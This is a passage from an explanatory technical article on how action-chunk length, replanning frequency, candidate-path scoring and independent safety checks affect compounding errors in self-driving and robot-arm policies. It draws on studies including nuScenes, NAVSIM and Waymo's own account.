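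Perception remains a larger gap. The Tartu policies assume that every nearby road user is visible and measured exactly. Gigapixel's student learns from images, but its simplified world contains no debris, bad weather or unusual obstacles. The teacher may also react to a pedestrian the student can't see.

Sisask and colleagues suggest explicit penalties for breaking some of the missing rules, such as by driving past a waiting pedestrian. They haven't found a general formula for deciding whether a car gave way correctly, so they propose learning this from human driving. SPICED, a 2026 method that *DriveZero* cites, already uses a small amount of human data to keep self-play close to human conventions.

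## Longer action sequences, repeated planning and safety checks while driving

The remedies described so far all change a policy's training. Without retraining the policy, engineers can also change how long the car follows each plan before replanning, or have other software check each plan before the car follows it.

### Half a second or two seconds

The car carries out a whole action chunk before the policy gets a new observation. The table compares chunks of 0.5 s and 2 s at 10 m/s.

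| | 0.5 s chunks | 2 s chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered per chunk | 5 m | 20 m |
| Decisions per minute | 120 | 30 |
| Sideways error if a plan points 2° off | 17 cm | 70 cm |
| Stopping distance if a pedestrian steps out just after a chunk begins | 13 m | 28 m |

The last row assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s² from the start of the next chunk. If the pedestrian is 25 m ahead, the car with short chunks stops in time, but the car with longer chunks hits them at about 6 m/s.

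Long chunks give the policy fewer chances to respond badly to its own errors. Suppose each new decision made the car's deviation 5% larger. After a minute, the deviation would be about 4 times its initial size with 2 s chunks and 350 times with 0.5 s chunks. But if each decision removed 20% of the deviation, short chunks would be better. After 2 s, 41% of the deviation would remain with short chunks and 80% with long ones. The best chunk length therefore depends on whether the policy has learned to correct its errors.

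When a policy drives a car, each action chunk is usually a planned path, and a controller repeatedly measures the car's position and steers it along that path. This provides some of the stability that the theorems on action chunks require, but the controller only corrects deviations from the planned path, so it will follow a path that leads off the road.

### How often a driving policy should replan

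*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) varied the replanning interval in 6 s simulations. The model receives a map and the positions of other road users, which replay their recorded paths. Yadav and Meisen trained one version only on recordings and another on both recordings and its own driving. The table shows the share of runs in which the car collided, on the nuScenes dataset and at a busy junction in Frankfurt.

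| New plan every | nuScenes, recordings only | nuScenes, own driving too | Junction, recordings only | Junction, own driving too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s (a single plan) | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

At the junction, the model trained on recordings collided almost ten times as often when it replanned every half second as when it planned only once. Training the model on its own driving prevented most of this increase, which suggests that its response to its own errors caused much of the increase. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) reports a similar pattern on three datasets. At the fastest replanning rate, training on the model's own driving reduced collisions by 17–35% and the off-road rate by 10–67%, but it made little difference when the model planned only once.

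Replayed traffic probably makes long plans look safer than they are, because a car that predicts the human's path well at the start rarely has to react.

In *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning*, Guo, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that longer intervals between plans led to fewer road departures but more collisions on nuPlan. Increasing the interval from 0.1 s to 2 s raised the score for left turns from 70.5 to 83.0 out of 100 but lowered the score for following another vehicle from 96.1 to 89.6. They think frequent replanning hurts steering because consecutive plans don't join smoothly. In one example, a car that kept replanning during a lane change made repeated unnecessary lane changes.

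One solution was to replan every 2 s but add a safety monitor. Between plans, the monitor predicts how other vehicles will respond to the current plan and triggers a new one if it detects danger. With replayed traffic, this system scored 88.9 overall, compared with 84.2 for replanning every 0.1 s.

### Do long chunks work by reducing compounding error?

Long action chunks are common in robotics, and researchers often credit them with reducing compounding error. If that is the main reason they help, teaching a policy to recover from its mistakes should remove most of their advantage. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to screw a leg into a table top.

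The policy received the last two camera observations, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before replanning. Carrying out about six actions worked best when the policy had learned from human demonstrations. Replanning after every action was best when the demonstrations came from a scripted program whose choices depended only on what the policy could also observe. After the researchers added hidden plans and pauses of varying length to the program, carrying out more actions before replanning worked better again. Human and scripted demonstrations differed in the same way on three other tasks.

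Zeng and colleagues conclude that long chunks mainly make up for the policy's lack of memory. A person who pauses before grasping the table leg knows how long they have waited. A policy that sees only two frames can't tell, so each new plan may be to wait a little longer. A long chunk can carry the arm past the pause.

They then used a version of HG-DAgger to reduce compounding error directly. For each of five chunk lengths, they let the policy run, marked the moment when each failed attempt went wrong, reset the simulation to that moment and recorded the expert's correction. They did this three times, each time adding 40 corrections to the original 200 demonstrations.

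If compounding error were the main problem, short chunks should have improved most. The best chunk length became only slightly shorter for the policy that had copied the simpler program, and didn't noticeably change for the one that had copied the program with hidden plans and pauses. The arm still kept lining up with the table leg without ever grasping it, because the corrections depended on hidden information too.

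Compounding error did matter when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the simpler program, chunks of four actions worked best. Beyond 200 demonstrations, adding more data barely changed the best chunk length.

Giving the policy a longer history was more effective. With 1,000 demonstrations that included pauses and hidden plans, policies that received 12–20 frames did best with chunks of fewer than four actions and succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts. The best two-frame policy used chunks of six actions and succeeded in 90.6%.

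The tests of compounding error cover only one task, and the question isn't settled. In the study behind the chunking theorem, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that long chunks helped even when the policy could observe everything the expert used. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this was due to the small dataset or to the expert failing about 30% of the time.

Replanning doesn't guarantee recovery either. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action in simulated robot-arm tasks and measured how the resulting deviation changed. Replanning often stopped the deviation from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. Goyal concludes that policies need explicit training in recovery.

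### What carries over from robot arms to cars

Human drivers also rely on memory. At a four-way stop, they remember who arrived first, and once they decide to pass a parked van, they stick to that decision. A policy with only one second of history may alternate between passing and waiting. Longer chunks or a longer history could make its driving more consistent, but a longer history can also make the copycat problem worse.

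Long chunks are riskier in a car than on a robot arm. An arm can usually stop while the objects on the table stay put, but a car at 10 m/s travels 20 m in two seconds, and the traffic around it keeps moving. Even on slow robot tasks, the policies that replanned most often did best when their demonstrations or history contained enough information. The robot results are therefore a reason to check what a driving policy can observe before lengthening its chunks, but they don't show how long a car's chunks should be.

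### Keeping a partly finished plan

A planner can also keep part of its old plan and revise the rest. Liu, Niedoba and colleagues (2025), in *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation*, did this with a diffusion model, which refines random noise into movements for all the road users in a scene. It works as follows:

1. It looks at a window of 15 or 20 steps of 0.1 s each. The first ten steps have already happened.
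2. It finishes the plan for the next step and leaves later steps increasingly noisy.
3. The simulator carries out the finished step.
4. The window moves forward by one step, and the model continues refining the old plan using everyone's new positions.

The movements for the next few tenths of a second are then almost fixed, while later ones can still change. This also saves computing time because the model doesn't start from pure noise at every step.

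To test the model's reactions, the researchers chose 1,440 scenes and slowed one vehicle in each so that it covered only half of its recorded path in 4 s. The model controlled all other road users. The researchers ran each scene three times and divided the number of collisions with the slowed vehicle by the number of runs.

| Method | Collision rate | Computing time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| One plan for the whole run | 0.052 | 0.07 min |
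| Partly finished plan, 20-step window | 0.024 | 0.20 min |
| Partly finished plan, 15-step window | 0.019 | 0.34 min |
| Predicts only the next step | 0.016 | 0.68 min |
| New 1 s plan at every step | 0.014 | 0.69 min |

The longer window is faster but reacts less well. The two window lengths differ by only about 22 collisions in 4,320 runs, so part of the difference may be chance. In ordinary recorded traffic, the longer window gave more accurate predictions than the shorter one, and both did better than replanning at every step. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up through repeated planning.

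*SceneDiffuser* (2024) describes a related method for the WOSAC test. Keeping a partly finished plan, rather than making a new one ten times a second, took a sixteenth as many runs of the network and produced more realistic traffic. Both studies used short simulations, so they don't show whether the benefit would last in simulations a minute long.

### Proposing 64 paths and scoring them

DrivoR, the planner that did well on NAVSIM but poorly on turns, proposes 64 paths and follows the one with the best predicted score. As *Driving on Registers* explains, only the proposed path $\tau_i$ closest to the human's path $\hat\tau$ counts in training:

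$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} = \min_i \lVert \tau_i - \hat\tau \rVert_1.$$

The other 63 can therefore be different, for example slower or further to one side.

A separate part of the network, the scorer, predicts the six parts of the NAVSIM score for every path. NAVSIM's software computes the correct values by checking each path against the recorded scene, so the scorer can learn from paths that would end in a crash.

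Having more paths to choose from helps up to a point. In one set of tests, the NAVSIM score was 80.1 with a single path, 87.6 with eight and 90.0 with 64, but 128 paths did not improve it further. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports a newer planner that also chooses from 64 paths and scores 95.6 on the first version of NAVSIM, slightly above the recorded human drivers.

### Rejecting a bad plan is not the same as recovering

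A scorer can only choose from the paths it receives. Suppose a car is a metre off centre and points towards the verge. If all 64 paths leave the road, the scorer can at best pick the one that leaves it last. It may also score the paths wrongly, because it relies on the same unfamiliar camera images.

In DrivoR, the scorer's training signal doesn't reach the part of the network that generates paths, so learning that a path is dangerous doesn't directly teach the planner to propose a safer one. The rule-based planner of Dauner and colleagues avoids this problem by building all its candidate paths around the lane's centre line, so a car that has drifted always has a path back to choose from.

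On the second version of NAVSIM, DrivoR scored lower when the car started in a shifted or rotated position. Its collision score fell from 98.8 in the original scenes to 90.2 in the displaced ones, where 100 is perfect. Its drivable-area score fell from 95.1 to 88.4, and its lane-keeping score from 94.0 to 50.1. The displaced scenes use rendered images, which may explain part of the drop. Training on 134,000 extra simulated examples raised the lane-keeping score in the displaced scenes only to 56.1.

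A scorer can also be too cautious. In *Driving on Memory*, the DrivoR versions without cameras often chose not to set off on Bench2Drive. Reweighting the planner's scores raised MemoryDrivoR's driving score from 26.6 to 34.7 without changing the paths it proposed.

A separate software layer can check and adjust a plan after the policy has made it. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added such a layer to an existing planner, VAD. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, although the car drove about a fifth further. The collision rate fell from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, which is still about one every 180 m. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the layer's feasibility check raised collisions from 10 to 17.

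### Waymo's independent check

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes a similar safeguard in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). According to the company, a separate AI-based system in the car checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This system acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps.

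This is a company's description of its own product, and it gives no safety figures for the driving software without the check. But it shows that a deployed system does not have to rely on the learned policy alone. A policy that would eventually drive off the road on its own could still be part of a safe car if another part of the system rejects its bad plans early enough.

The effect of a safety check on compounding errors depends on its design. If the check only looks for collisions and road departures within the next few seconds, it will pass a series of plans that each move the car 4 cm to the left. It will reject a plan only when the car is close to the edge, and the car then needs a safe alternative. Stopping may be reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway. If the check uses the same faulty detections as the planner, it also can't reliably catch a plan that ignores a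 pedestrian.

### What evidence from real roads can show

Waymo's 200 million miles of driving are strong evidence that a complete system can keep small errors from regularly growing into crashes. They don't show whether the policy or the rest of the system corrects those errors.

Every intervention also interrupts the compounding that a study would need to observe. Suppose a policy's plans get steadily worse for 40 seconds, until the safety layer rejects one and the car returns to its lane, where the policy continues from a familiar position. The trip looks uneventful in the public record, and the crash rate might not rise with the length of the drive even if the policy's errors compound badly between interventions.

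The same applies to cars with a human supervisor. Drivers using comma.ai's policies could take over whenever the car drifted, and NVIDIA's 500 km between takeovers is an average. Neither result shows whether takeovers become more likely the longer the policy drives without help. Crashes per mile have the same limitation, and long trips also tend to include more motorway driving.

Companies could investigate this with their own logs by recording how far the car was from its intended path, how often the safety layer rejected a plan, and how long the policy had been driving since the last correction. If rejections became more frequent as the time since the last correction grew, on similar roads, that would suggest compounding errors. Engineers could also replay the moments before each intervention in a simulator with the safety layer switched off, to see whether the policy would have recovered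 by itself.
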